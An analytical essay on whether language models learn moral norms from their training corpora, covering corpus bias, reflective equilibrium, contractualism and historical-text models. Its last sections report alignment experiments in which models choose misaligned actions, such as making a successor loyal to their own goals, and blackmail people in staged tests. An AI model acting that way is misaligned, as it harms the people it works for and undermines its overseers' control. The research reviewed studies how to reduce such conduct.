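Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. They argue that treating morality the same way is a category error because moral questions have no single answer that anyone could verify. But they also say that discrimination against Roma is wrong even where most people support it. If a majority can be mistaken about a moral question, the question must have a right answer. Condorcet's theorem requires that a right answer exist, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to verify it.

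Still, someone could weigh the ox to find out how accurate the crowd was, whereas nobody can check moral judges that way. We can only estimate their reliability from other moral judgments we already trust. The vote itself doesn't help, since a split of 61 to 40 is about what we would expect whether the judges are right 60 percent of the time or wrong 60 percent of the time.

We can at least look for reasons to distrust particular judges. Slaveholders profited from believing that slavery was permissible, and husbands benefited from the manual's rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people whom a harm directly affects, partly because they tend to know more about it. Agreement is most convincing when people in very different positions reach it separately and none of them particularly benefits from it. Norms against murder, treachery and cruelty for fun do fairly well by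 this standard, at least within a community, while the manual's rule does badly.

### Using the record against itself

A corpus also contains arguments, and an argument can be good even if almost nobody accepts it. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a speech in 1852 on what the Fourth of July means to a slave. He pointed out that Virginia punished seventy-two crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two of those if a white man did. Nobody passes such laws for animals, so the legislators had already accepted that slaves were responsible human beings. Douglass also held his audience to the Declaration of Independence, which they were celebrating. In Brandom's terms, he showed that defenders of slavery had commitments incompatible with it.

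In *Learning When Not to Measure*, Rathje (2024) argues that people have an "ethical compass" that lets them break with a harmful culture, while language model training captures only cultural learning and social feedback. The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because the culture includes Douglass's speech, and a model trained on that speech has learned from someone who did break with slavery. This doesn't show that the model could find the next such argument itself, though Rathje allows that a compass could emerge from training.

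Reflective equilibrium is a method for making this kind of criticism systematic. Jiang and colleagues trace it to the American philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting people's judgments about particular cases and looking for principles that explain them. They regard this proposal as a forerunner of Delphi. By 1971, Rawls thought ethics had to "work from both ends", so that principles could also correct the judgments.

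For the letters, it might go like this:

1. We start with the judgment that you shouldn't read your flatmate's letters, and explain it by the principle that whoever writes a letter chooses who reads it.
2. The principle conflicts with the husband's privilege. The privilege rests only on his supposed authority over his wife, and we have more confidence in the principle, so we reject the privilege.
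3. The principle also conflicts with letting an executor open a dead man's letters. Here we have more confidence in the judgment, because someone has to pay the dead man's debts, so we add an exception to the principle.
4. We keep going until our principles and judgments fit together.

A corpus is a good place to start because it contains the judgments, several competing principles and many of the objections. But people can resolve a contradiction in more than one way. Frederick Douglass pointed out a contradiction between equality and slavery, and in 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, resolved it by giving up equality. He said that the founders of the United States had been wrong to assume that the races were equal, and that the Confederacy rested on the opposite idea.

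Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They list reflective equilibrium among the approaches that assume rational people would eventually converge on one ethics given enough time and information. They doubt that assumption because some disagreements persist even when people have more of both. For example, some cultures think it fair to give everyone an equal share, while others distribute according to need, effort or rank.

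A defender of the method has a good answer to Stephens. Rawls came to think that people should also test their views against rival theories and everything else they know. Stephens's position depended on the false claim that black people were naturally inferior, and Douglass's own writing was evidence against that claim. Many oppressive norms rest on factual claims like this one, and a corpus often contains the evidence to refute them.

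Internal criticism answers Leibo and colleagues less well. They accept that better information and argument may settle some disagreements, but not those that stem from incompatible values. When two consistent positions are both compatible with all the facts, the corpus contains a case for each, and internal criticism gives no reason to prefer either. It also works badly for norms that nobody in the corpus ever challenged. It can therefore justify norms such as the ban on slavery, which people have argued about at length and whose opponents turned out to rely on errors or special pleading.

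### Axioms that training can't change

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, thinks a machine needs moral axioms to decide which norms to keep when revising them, and that it shouldn't learn these axioms from data. A model whose moral beliefs are true only because its training data happened to be good is lucky, since worse data would have given it the opposite beliefs. His main example is Tay, a chatbot that repeated the abuse Twitter users sent it.

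Olson wants a system to trace each norm it learns back to a first principle. If a troll says that people should hate some group, the system can record this as evidence of what the troll thinks and still reject the norm. Conventions have no first principle behind them, so the system can learn them from people.

Olson and Forbus (2022) tested this idea in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. They gave a program a duty to help others and prohibitions on harming them, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and restricting their access to resources. They trained the program on reversed verdicts about 109 acts from psychological studies, 34 of which they classed as moral and 75 as conventional. In this "Inverted World", people are obliged to hit each other and to eat with their fingers.

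Without the axioms, the program got all 34 moral cases wrong. With them it got 28 right, and it still learned 74 of the 75 reversed conventions. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which it had classified as a kind of harm.

All six moral failures involved the duty to help. The program blocked the reversed verdict in only one of the seven cases that depended on this duty. A prohibition on harm covers every way of harming, so the program needs only the fact that kicking a dog harms it to infer that kicking dogs is forbidden. But a duty to help doesn't imply a duty to share your lunch, because you could help in some other way.

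The experiment shows that a program can keep fixed prohibitions under hostile training, which is useful if trolls will talk to it. It doesn't show that these are the right prohibitions. Where the original studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that matched their axioms. If they had included a prohibition on wives prying into their husbands' affairs, the program would probably have kept the manual's ban on opening his letters under the same training.

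Olson describes the axioms as norms that people collectively agree on but can't explain, and suggests looking for them in religion, Kant or psychologists' research on moral concerns. But if a norm qualifies as an axiom because people agree on it, choosing axioms is again a matter of counting opinions. Olson also considers the objection that the axioms rest on nothing better than "because God says we should", with the programmers as God. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of any particular society, though he thinks the objection needs more work.

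Abstraction helps somewhat, since nearly everyone accepts some principle against harm, but it also makes the axioms less informative. We can use the axiom against unfairness to reject the manual's rule only if we add our own view of what is fair, which the manual's author would have disagreed with.

Olson also relies on the psychologist Elliot Turiel's finding that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions, for instance by thinking that a moral rule would still apply if someone in authority said otherwise. Turiel held that people everywhere develop certain moral principles, such as minimising harm and maximising equality. Leibo and colleagues think evidence from other cultures refutes this claim. If they are right, Olson can't assume that everyone would arrive at the same axioms. It doesn't follow that cruelty is wrong only by convention, because the principles people develop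 show only what they think is wrong.

It makes more sense to treat the axioms as judgments that have survived much reflection and that developers have decided not to let a model revise. Developers can have good reasons for that decision, as Tay showed, even if the axioms aren't self-evident. But people who live with the system can then ask why they should accept the developers' choice.

### What the people affected could accept

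Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers should be able to justify a system's standards to each person with a stake in them, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This requirement comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, the view that norms get their authority from an agreement people would have reason to accept. The requirement also resembles Habermas's idea that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it.

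Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy one, so adding up preferences would favour it. But the copyright holders have a reasonable objection, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that they might deserve a veto. Similarly, even if a large majority of the texts in a corpus support a norm, anyone who relies on it still has to answer the people who lose out.

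Actual agreement, however, is rare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly treats fair deliberation as the ideal and recommends less demanding approximations when time or computing power is short. The columnist's rule could be one such approximation, since an agent doesn't need to consult anyone before leaving a stranger's letter alone.

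A hypothetical agreement is someone's prediction that people would agree. A corpus helps with the prediction because it contains so many past objections, but the developer making it may want a particular answer. The manual's author could have predicted that any sensible wife would accept his rule, when an actual wife could have told him he was wrong. Talat and colleagues call deriving norms from a fixed set of judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part.

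Contractualism has its own problem, which is that deciding what people could "reasonably" reject already requires a moral view. A slaveholder would have rejected abolition, and we need such a view to call his objection unreasonable. This makes contractualism a poor explanation of why slavery is wrong. It does better on new questions and on those that divide decent people, where there may be no answer until people settle on one. Leibo and colleagues point out that people often accept a judge's ruling they dislike because they accept the procedure. Unlike a court or a legislature, a training corpus can't give a disputed norm authority in this way.

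One such question is how much of a user's inbox an agent may read. The user can consent for herself, but the messages come from people who chose to write to her and may not know that she uses an agent. The columnist's reason suggests that these senders have a say. She was writing about flatmates and husbands, so a developer who wants to know whether senders would mind an agent reading their messages will have to ask them.

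## Whose norms does a corpus record, and which does it miss?

Even as evidence of what people think, a corpus covers some people and some norms much better than others. An internet forum may hold thousands of complaints about flatmates who open letters, mostly from young English speakers. A village where nobody would consider opening someone else's letter probably leaves no text about it. Developers can try to correct for such gaps, but they need a standard from outside the corpus for what belongs in it.

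### Who wrote the text

English is the first language of about 5 percent of people. It made up about 45 percent of the web in 2021 and 93 percent of GPT-3's training data, according to figures in Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. GPT-3 learned from 181 billion English words and only 190 million Chinese ones. Internet access was also uneven, ranging in 2019 from 98 percent of people in Norway to 8 percent in Burundi. Newer models train on more languages, but people who are offline still don't contribute to the web.

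In 2021, before GPT-3's public release, Johnson and colleagues asked it to summarise texts whose values differ from those common in the United States. One was an Australian firearms law that makes owning a gun a privilege, subject to public safety. Four of the six summaries kept this idea fairly well. Another warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to lobby against the bill. Of twenty summaries of a 2015 speech by Angela Merkel in defence of admitting refugees, six were faithful and ten altered its values. One favoured limiting immigration. GPT-3 preserved the values in United Nations documents better.

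This is weak evidence of an American bias. The team picked the texts and the examples, and GPT-3 interpreted text poorly by current standards. It turned Simone de Beauvoir's ironic portrait of male vanity into advice that women prefer dangerous men, but a model can miss irony without having an American bias. The firearms summary is stronger evidence because it contains a recognisably American argument that isn't in the law, but it was one of six summaries.

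Comparisons with international surveys are more systematic. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave models psychological tests that people around the world had taken. The models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The more a population differed culturally from these societies, the less the models tended to resemble it (r = −0.70). Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reports that BLOOM and Qwen, two models with more multilingual training, were less WEIRD than GPT-4.

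Recent studies still find this skew. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when models were asked to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell among those of Catholic European countries. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country's, but not far enough. Changing the language didn't solve the problem either. When Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one model moral questions in several languages, its answers varied but didn't preserve the moral differences between countries, and they fitted WEIRD countries best.

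Most of these tests used models that had been through post-training, so some of the skew may come from the people who rated answers rather than from the corpus. Johnson and colleagues mention an early OpenAI dataset for steering a model's values, for which 74 percent of the raters were US citizens. A model's default answers also show only part of what it has learned. If naming a country in the prompt moves the answers closer to that country's norms, the model must have learned something about those norms.

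### Who labelled the norms

The datasets that researchers use to test moral judgment have a similar skew. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues) surveys 45 of them. It lists 27 that are linked by borrowing, most of which go back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. All three rely mainly on Reddit and crowd workers. Reddit's users are disproportionately young North American men, and crowd workers are often young, liberal and North American too. The ETHICS team published no demographic information about its annotators.

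Translating a dataset doesn't necessarily change whose norms it records. OpenAI commissioned human translations of a popular benchmark, but the translated moral questions still concern US moral standards in 2020. Clausen and colleagues found few datasets written from scratch for another culture.

The Norm Bank includes parts of all three datasets, so the base models that did well on it matched the judgments of a rather narrow group of people. One of the datasets, Social-Chem-101, draws on the archive of the American advice column Dear Abby.

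### What people leave unsaid

People rarely write about things that everyone does. The computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013, and pointed out that web text mentions murder more often than blinking. The same bias affects norms, because hardly anyone writes about ordinary cases of following them, such as a neighbour returning a ladder on time.

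Suppose the people of a small town borrow things from each other about a thousand times a year, and sometimes write about it:

| What the borrower does | Times a year | Average mentions each time | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the item on time | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Returns it late | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Never returns it | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Counting mentions ranks the three kinds of behaviour in the reverse of how common they are. Borrowers who never return things account for 57 percent of the mentions but only 0.2 percent of the loans. A program that took often-mentioned behaviour to be normal would conclude that keeping a neighbour's ladder is the most acceptable of the three. Dividing the total mentions of each kind of behaviour by its average mentions per occasion would correct the count, but the text doesn't contain those averages. Someone would have to observe the town to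 find them.

Reading the mentions works much better than counting them. If 19 of the 20 mentions of a borrower who kept something are condemnations, 7 of the 10 mentions of lateness are complaints, and nobody complains about punctual returns, the condemnation rates of 95, 70 and 0 percent rank the three behaviors correctly by acceptability. Complaints about breaches also reveal many of the norms that people follow without comment, because a complaint implies what the writer expected. A reader of "It's been three weeks and he still has my ladder" can infer that borrowers normally return things sooner, even if nobody ever describes a punctual return.

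Complaints are most useful as evidence of norms that people break now and then. If nobody in a town has ever sold a borrowed ladder back to its owner, nobody will have complained about it. A reader can still infer from what people say about ownership that this would be wrong, but the text doesn't state the norm. The number of complaints is also a bad guide to seriousness, since people complain far more about bad parking than about poisoning, which is much rarer.

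An absence of complaints is also ambiguous. Perhaps nobody does the thing in question, or everyone does it and nobody minds, or the people who mind have no way to publish. Few wives who resented their husbands' privilege of opening their letters got their objections into print, so a corpus of household manuals could make the privilege look uncontroversial. Surveys have an advantage here because an interviewer can ask people about norms they would never write about.

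### Norms of a particular time

A corpus also reflects when people wrote it. Several groups have recently trained language models entirely on old text, which helps test whether models learn their norms from text. If they do, these models should reach different judgments from models trained on modern text.

Talkie, released in 2026 by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, is a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete twelve sentences about disputed practices, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". The two models' completions expressed opposite views on ten of the twelve. Talkie's completions described spanking as justifiable because it stops the child from doing worse, and interracial marriage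 as unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

The direction of this result is convincing, but the figure of ten out of twelve does not measure how far norms have changed. Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, some of them because opinion had moved a long way since the 1970s. GPT-5.5 did not take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so they restricted it to a positive or negative verdict. GPT-5.5 also differs from Talkie in size and post-training. Talkie's developers released a matching model trained on modern web text, which would have made a fairer comparison.

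It is also unclear how well Talkie represents the opinions of its period. Yakura and colleagues could compare its verdicts with Gallup polls on eight of the topics, and the majority of respondents agreed with Talkie on five. Tossing a coin would match the majority on four, on average. The polls date from 1936 or later, so some mismatches may reflect changes in opinion after 1930.

Talkie doesn't reflect one precise period. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes it as ranging across the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When asked who the president was, it sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Its answer about spanking may therefore blend the views of several generations. The characters it invents tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen, which Res Obscura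 attributes to the sort of people who got into print.

Models with other cutoff dates could help. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. To keep modern ideas out of its post-training, the researchers allowed only answers whose vocabulary came from historical documents. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth at the University of Zurich, reports that their Ranke-4B models reproduce the normative judgments of their periods more reliably than modern models given historical prompts, though the team announced this before publishing detailed results. According to the programming news site daily.dev, the Ranke-4B family has cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. If these models differ only in their text, comparing their answers would show the effect of a few decades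 of writing, without the differences in size and post-training that complicate the comparison between Talkie and GPT-5.5.

Even a perfect model of old text would only model what people published. *Chronologic* (2026) points out that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that modelling texts may not produce a model of the minds behind them. For example, a clergyman's sermon against drinking is evidence of what he thought proper to preach, but he may have drunk himself.

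Current corpora have a similar problem with recent practices. People have written about opening other people's letters for centuries, but about software agents that read e-mail for only a few years. A corpus may therefore contain a settled norm about the letters but only the beginnings of an argument about the agents.

### Fiction, propaganda and machine-written text

When a film villain says that only fools keep promises, his line isn't evidence against keeping promises. A model can learn from the whole script that he is the villain, but this is much harder to learn from a single line. Clausen and colleagues list datasets that take their scenarios from film scripts and text-based games. They caution that games may include unrealistic situations, so a game in which players profit from theft doesn't show how often real thieves profit, or how players would judge a real theft.

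Under censorship, a corpus can show near-unanimous support for a norm because dissenters couldn't publish. It would still be good evidence of what the authorities demanded. CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark, openly bases its definition of morality on Confucianism and the Communist Party's concept of civic morality. Clausen and colleagues regard this political dependency as a possible problem for evaluating moral judgment. But users of CMoralEval at least know whose standard they are applying, which isn't true of many of the datasets Clausen and colleagues surveyed. Eight give no theoretical basis for their idea of morality.

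People also write differently depending on who may be reading. Someone answering an interviewer's questions may give the respectable answer. Anonymous forums reduce the pressure to do so, but they attract abuse that the writers might not defend in person, so neither kind of text can be assumed to be sincere.

Machines write a growing share of the written record, including much of the K2-Horizon project's pretraining data. Their text can make a disagreement look smaller than it is. Suppose 70 percent of human writers accept a norm and 30 percent reject it, and a model trained on their writing always gives the majority view. If the model generates as much text as the people wrote, the minority view makes up only 15 percent of the combined corpus. If a second model, trained on that corpus, also gives only the majority view and doubles the amount of text again, the figure falls to 7.5 percent,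 even though the human writers' views haven't changed.

A model that reproduced both views in proportion would leave the figure at 30 percent, but at least some current models don't do this. When Yakura and colleagues sampled GPT-5.5 repeatedly, its answers on each topic converged on a single word, while Talkie's answers were split on euthanasia and physical discipline.

Researchers have also started using models to write and label moral test cases. Clausen and colleagues object that this is circular, because the test then partly measures whether one model agrees with another. They think it may be acceptable when someone has clearly stated the principles for judging the cases. But most such studies claim to measure what people think, and that requires people's own judgments.

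### The selection problem

Developers can reduce all of these faults by collecting more text in neglected languages, giving it more weight, and removing old prejudices and machine-written filler. But to do this, they have to decide what the corpus ought to contain.

Suppose two countries disagree about a norm. Country A has 300 million people, who wrote 90 percent of the corpus, and 80 percent of them accept the norm. Country B has 1.2 billion people, who wrote the other 10 percent, and only 20 percent of them accept it. If the text is representative of each country's opinion, support for the norm depends on the weighting:

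- If every text counts equally, support is 74 percent.
- If every person counts equally, support is 32 percent.
- If each country counts equally, support is 50 percent.

One could also give extra weight to the people whom the norm affects most. The corpus contains arguments for several of these weightings, and also for giving the final say to scholars, priests or husbands. Anyone who searches it for the right standard must still decide which of its arguments to accept.

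Filtering raises the same difficulty. A filter that dropped everything published before 1900 might remove the household manual, but it would also remove Frederick Douglass's 1852 speech. A developer who wants to keep the speech and drop the manual needs a view about slavery and marriage. That view may be well founded, but a developer who has used it to remove the manual can't then cite the corpus as independent support for the advice columnist's rule.

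The problem is less serious if the aim is only to describe what people think. A developer who wants to know what Australians think about guns can check the corpus against a representative survey, and can remove duplicate pages without taking a moral view. The problem becomes serious when someone wants norms to follow. Clausen and colleagues recommend representative samples wherever researchers use human judgments, but add that perfect representation "would not give correct moral answers per se".

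### Choosing a tradition openly

One response is to openly choose a standard. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, built training data from a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven experts in three teams put questions to several language models and kept the questions that drew at least one answer unacceptable under the framework. They then wrote better answers, either from scratch or by revising a model's answer. This produced about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 pairs in which one answer is better than the other.

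Under the framework, answers should distinguish scholarly consensus from majority and minority opinions, and leave a matter open where the tradition does. They may also challenge a question's assumptions about ideas such as rights or autonomy.

Sencar and colleagues then had experts compare the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each one. The experts preferred the model trained on the written answers in 51.3 percent of judgments and the baseline model in 14.4 percent. Adding the pairs made a smaller difference, 28.0 against 20.9 percent, which could easily have been chance. The experiment shows that a few thousand examples can bring a model noticeably closer to a stated framework, but the experts' preferences are not evidence of whether the framework is right.

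Sencar and colleagues say their data don't represent the distribution of opinion among Muslims, and so accept that the standard comes from scholars and not from how often views appear in text. Islamic tradition does treat certain texts as authoritative, above all the Qur'an, but believers have reasons for doing so, and centuries of scholarship on how to interpret those texts. Nobody has comparable reasons to treat a web crawl as authoritative. Someone outside the tradition would need a further reason to accept the result, but would know which standard to dispute.

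### Adapting a model to a smaller group

Developers could also start with a general model and adapt it to a group whose norms differ from the majority's. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, did this by reversing norms that crowd workers had written. They used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to define a reversal. An act that isn't forbidden is either obligatory or optional, so "You should not eat meat" has two reversals, "You should eat meat" and "It is okay to eat meat".

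Kiehne and colleagues made one dataset for each kind of altered norm and changed the labels on the acts to match. A model should label an act of fat shaming immoral when given the norm "Fat shaming is mean", but accept both the act and avoiding it when given "It's okay to fat shame". They report that models can learn to apply such altered norms with high accuracy.

Real minorities, however, reject some of the majority's norms and share others, rather than reversing them all. Vegetarians reject the common view that eating meat is permissible, mostly for reasons that other people also recognise, but agree with their neighbours about theft. Kiehne and colleagues used artificial norms because they couldn't get adequate collections of documents for real subgroups, so their method doesn't make up for the missing text. It also requires someone to state the group's norms, and the people who speak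 for a group may leave out its dissenters. For example, a model adapted to the norms of the household manual's readers might represent the husbands' norms accurately but not the wives'.

### Representing several traditions

Sencar and colleagues mention two options for developers who don't want to favour one tradition: having a model present a range of reasonable views, or letting users specify which values it should apply. Johnson and colleagues defend a form of pluralism in which several conflicting values can be legitimate. They warn that even choosing a written "constitution" for a model favours some frameworks over others.

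Presenting a range of views is often the best way to answer a question about a disputed norm, and it avoids the false unanimity of machine-written text. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Pluralists such as Johnson and colleagues accept this too, saying that some values may be more coherent, more inclusive or better suited to a situation than others. Letting users choose works well when only they are affected, but badly if a husband tells an agent to apply the manual's rule to his wife's inbox.

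Presenting several views also doesn't settle what a system should do when it has to act. An agent can explain how three traditions regard a wife's privacy, but it must still decide whether to open her messages.

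## How far do norms in training text shape what a model does?

The guidance claim is that a system that has recovered norms from text acts on them. Researchers can test this only by observing what systems do, because an agent that can explain why a wife's messages are private may still open them. In 2026, several groups changed the text that models learn from and found that this changed the models' behavior, sometimes by a lot. But text about AI systems seems to affect a model's behavior more than the norms people state for each other, and a little contrary training afterwards can undo the effect.

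### Alignment by default

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* makes the strongest case for the guidance claim. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom imagined a machine that might understand human values perfectly well and still turn everything into paperclips. The essay accepts that such a machine is possible, but argues that developers have built something else:

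1. To predict human text well, a model has to learn what tends to follow a promise, an accusation or a plea for help, including which responses people consider appropriate.
2. What words mean depends on how people use them, so a model can't learn the meanings without also learning these norms.
3. A model generates text from what it learned by predicting text. Unless something steers it elsewhere, it therefore tends to respond as people would think reasonable. The essay calls this tendency a normative prior.
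4. Post-training makes some of these existing tendencies stronger and others weaker, and creates few new ones.
5. So we should expect a model trained on human text to be partly aligned by default, and more so as models get better at learning from text.

The third step is the doubtful one, because people also write about unreasonable conduct. The essay acknowledges that models "inherit all of us". It cites Anthropic research on a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with desperation. Strengthening the pattern made the model blackmail people more often in a test, and Anthropic traces the pattern to pretraining. The essay also cites a study that compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where people reward cooperation and take revenge, the base models did better by nearly ten to one.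 Both findings suggest that models learn human conduct from text, but neither suggests that they learn more good conduct than bad.

According to the essay, two findings would refute its view. One is that base models behave no more like humans under some prompts than under others. The other is that post-training could align a system that had learned from nothing human (no language, demonstrations or feedback) as easily as it aligns a language model.

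Neither finding is at all likely, even if the guidance claim is false. Any working base model continues a sermon differently from a ransom note, whether or not norms affect its behavior. A system without language would be hard to align because nobody could tell it what they wanted. A more informative test would be to change the norms in the training text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model behaves differently.

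### A model that can play any part

A model that can continue any human text can write both a considerate flatmate and one who reads other people's letters, but knowing what each would do doesn't make the model care about anyone's letters. The essay raises this objection itself and replies that a model trained on the full range of human judgment has absorbed the structure that makes post-training work. This may well be true, but it means only that the norms are available for developers to use, which is less than the guidance claim requires.

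Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest a better answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. People who use a chatbot are then interacting with something like a character in a story. If they are right, the range of characters a model can simulate matters less than which one post-training brings out. A model simulating a considerate assistant would find the flight confirmation and leave the rest of the inbox alone, because that is what such a character does, and the model would have learned this from text. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything in the model besides the Assistant has aims of its own. If something does, the Assistant's good character would be less reassuring.

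The essay's claim that post-training selects among existing tendencies can be made more exact. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for what happens when developers train a model to earn a reward without straying too far from the original:

P_new(answer) = P_base(answer) · exp(β · r(answer)) / Z

Here P_base is the probability that the model gave the answer before this training, r is the reward for the answer, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actual training only approximates this formula.

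Suppose a base model that has to find a flight confirmation opens only that message 90 percent of the time and reads the whole inbox 10 percent of the time. If both earn the same reward, training doesn't change these percentages. But the model may find more flights by reading everything. If that raises β · r by 2.2, the odds of reading everything rise about 9-fold, and the two become equally likely. If it raises β · r by 4.4, the odds rise about 81-fold, and the model reads the whole inbox 90 percent of the time.

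The essay is right that this kind of training reweights what the model could already do, but a strong enough reward can still reverse the model's original tendencies.

### Changing what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested directly whether text about AI affects how models behave. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's, and each document explained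 why the AI rejected the alternative.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions, but the researchers generated none for the other 1,503. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

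| Training text | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 percent is very large for 1 percent of the text, and the other questions show that the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. The documents about misaligned AI had much less effect.

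These results somewhat weaken the case for alignment by default. The model trained on ordinary text and the models trained with added documents all had the same advice columns, sermons and court judgments in their training data, yet their rates of misaligned answers ranged from 9 to 51 percent. The model trained on ordinary text did little better than chance, perhaps partly because it was small and the researchers had made the misaligned options tempting. The filtered model's results support the essay more. Its training data contained little about how AIs behave, but it chose the aligned action 69 to 78 percent of the time, perhaps because it applied norms for people instead.

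Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the one trained on documents about aligned AI did so 9 percent of the time. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text, so models don't simply copy the AI behavior described in their training text.

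Choosing between two described actions is also very different from acting. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still scored in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller.

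The difference mostly disappeared on other tests. In conversations, the copy trained on text about aligned AI and the copy trained on text about misaligned AI usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The three also had similar average scores in tests where they worked as agents, such as on coding problems they could pass only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of text may make misalignment more prominent to a model, and so make it easier for later training to improve its behaviour.

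Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success when they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail in a staged test fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

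The two results are less contradictory than they look because the experiments used different training tasks and documents. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model harmless, which reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's used mathematics and code. Anthropic's documents also explained a whole character, whereas OpenAI's described AIs making particular choices. OpenAI's experiment is the better guide to what happens when developers teach a model good conduct through text and then focus its training on something else, though it tested only one model and one set of documents.

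### Values in the reward

Post-training may fail to correct what a model learned from text because the reward often comes from another model that also learned from text. This reward model predicts which answers people would prefer, and developers usually build it from a pretrained language model.

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier study, a Gemma-based reward model ranked versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" highest,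 although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

Before any post-training, the Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. Christian and colleagues also trained their own pairs of reward models on identical preferences. In one pair, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In their other experiments, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons between answers. A pair that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still had a large gap, possibly because that team's method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

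These results suggest that pretraining also shapes the standards applied in post-training, which people who write about alignment often picture as an outside check on the model. They don't show which training text was responsible, because Christian and colleagues compared finished models and didn't vary the text. Gemma and Llama also differ in other ways. And a preference for "love" over "freedom" in a one-word answer is quite different from a norm about what to do.

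### Norms for people and descriptions of AIs

A corpus might influence a model through norms that people state, such as the columnist's "You shouldn't read other people's letters", or through descriptions of how AIs behave, which the model then matches. The documents that Tice and colleagues added contained both, since they described what an AI did and gave its reasons. But the filtering experiment suggests that the descriptions had an effect, because removing text about AI improved the model's answers even though the filter wasn't meant to remove norms for people.

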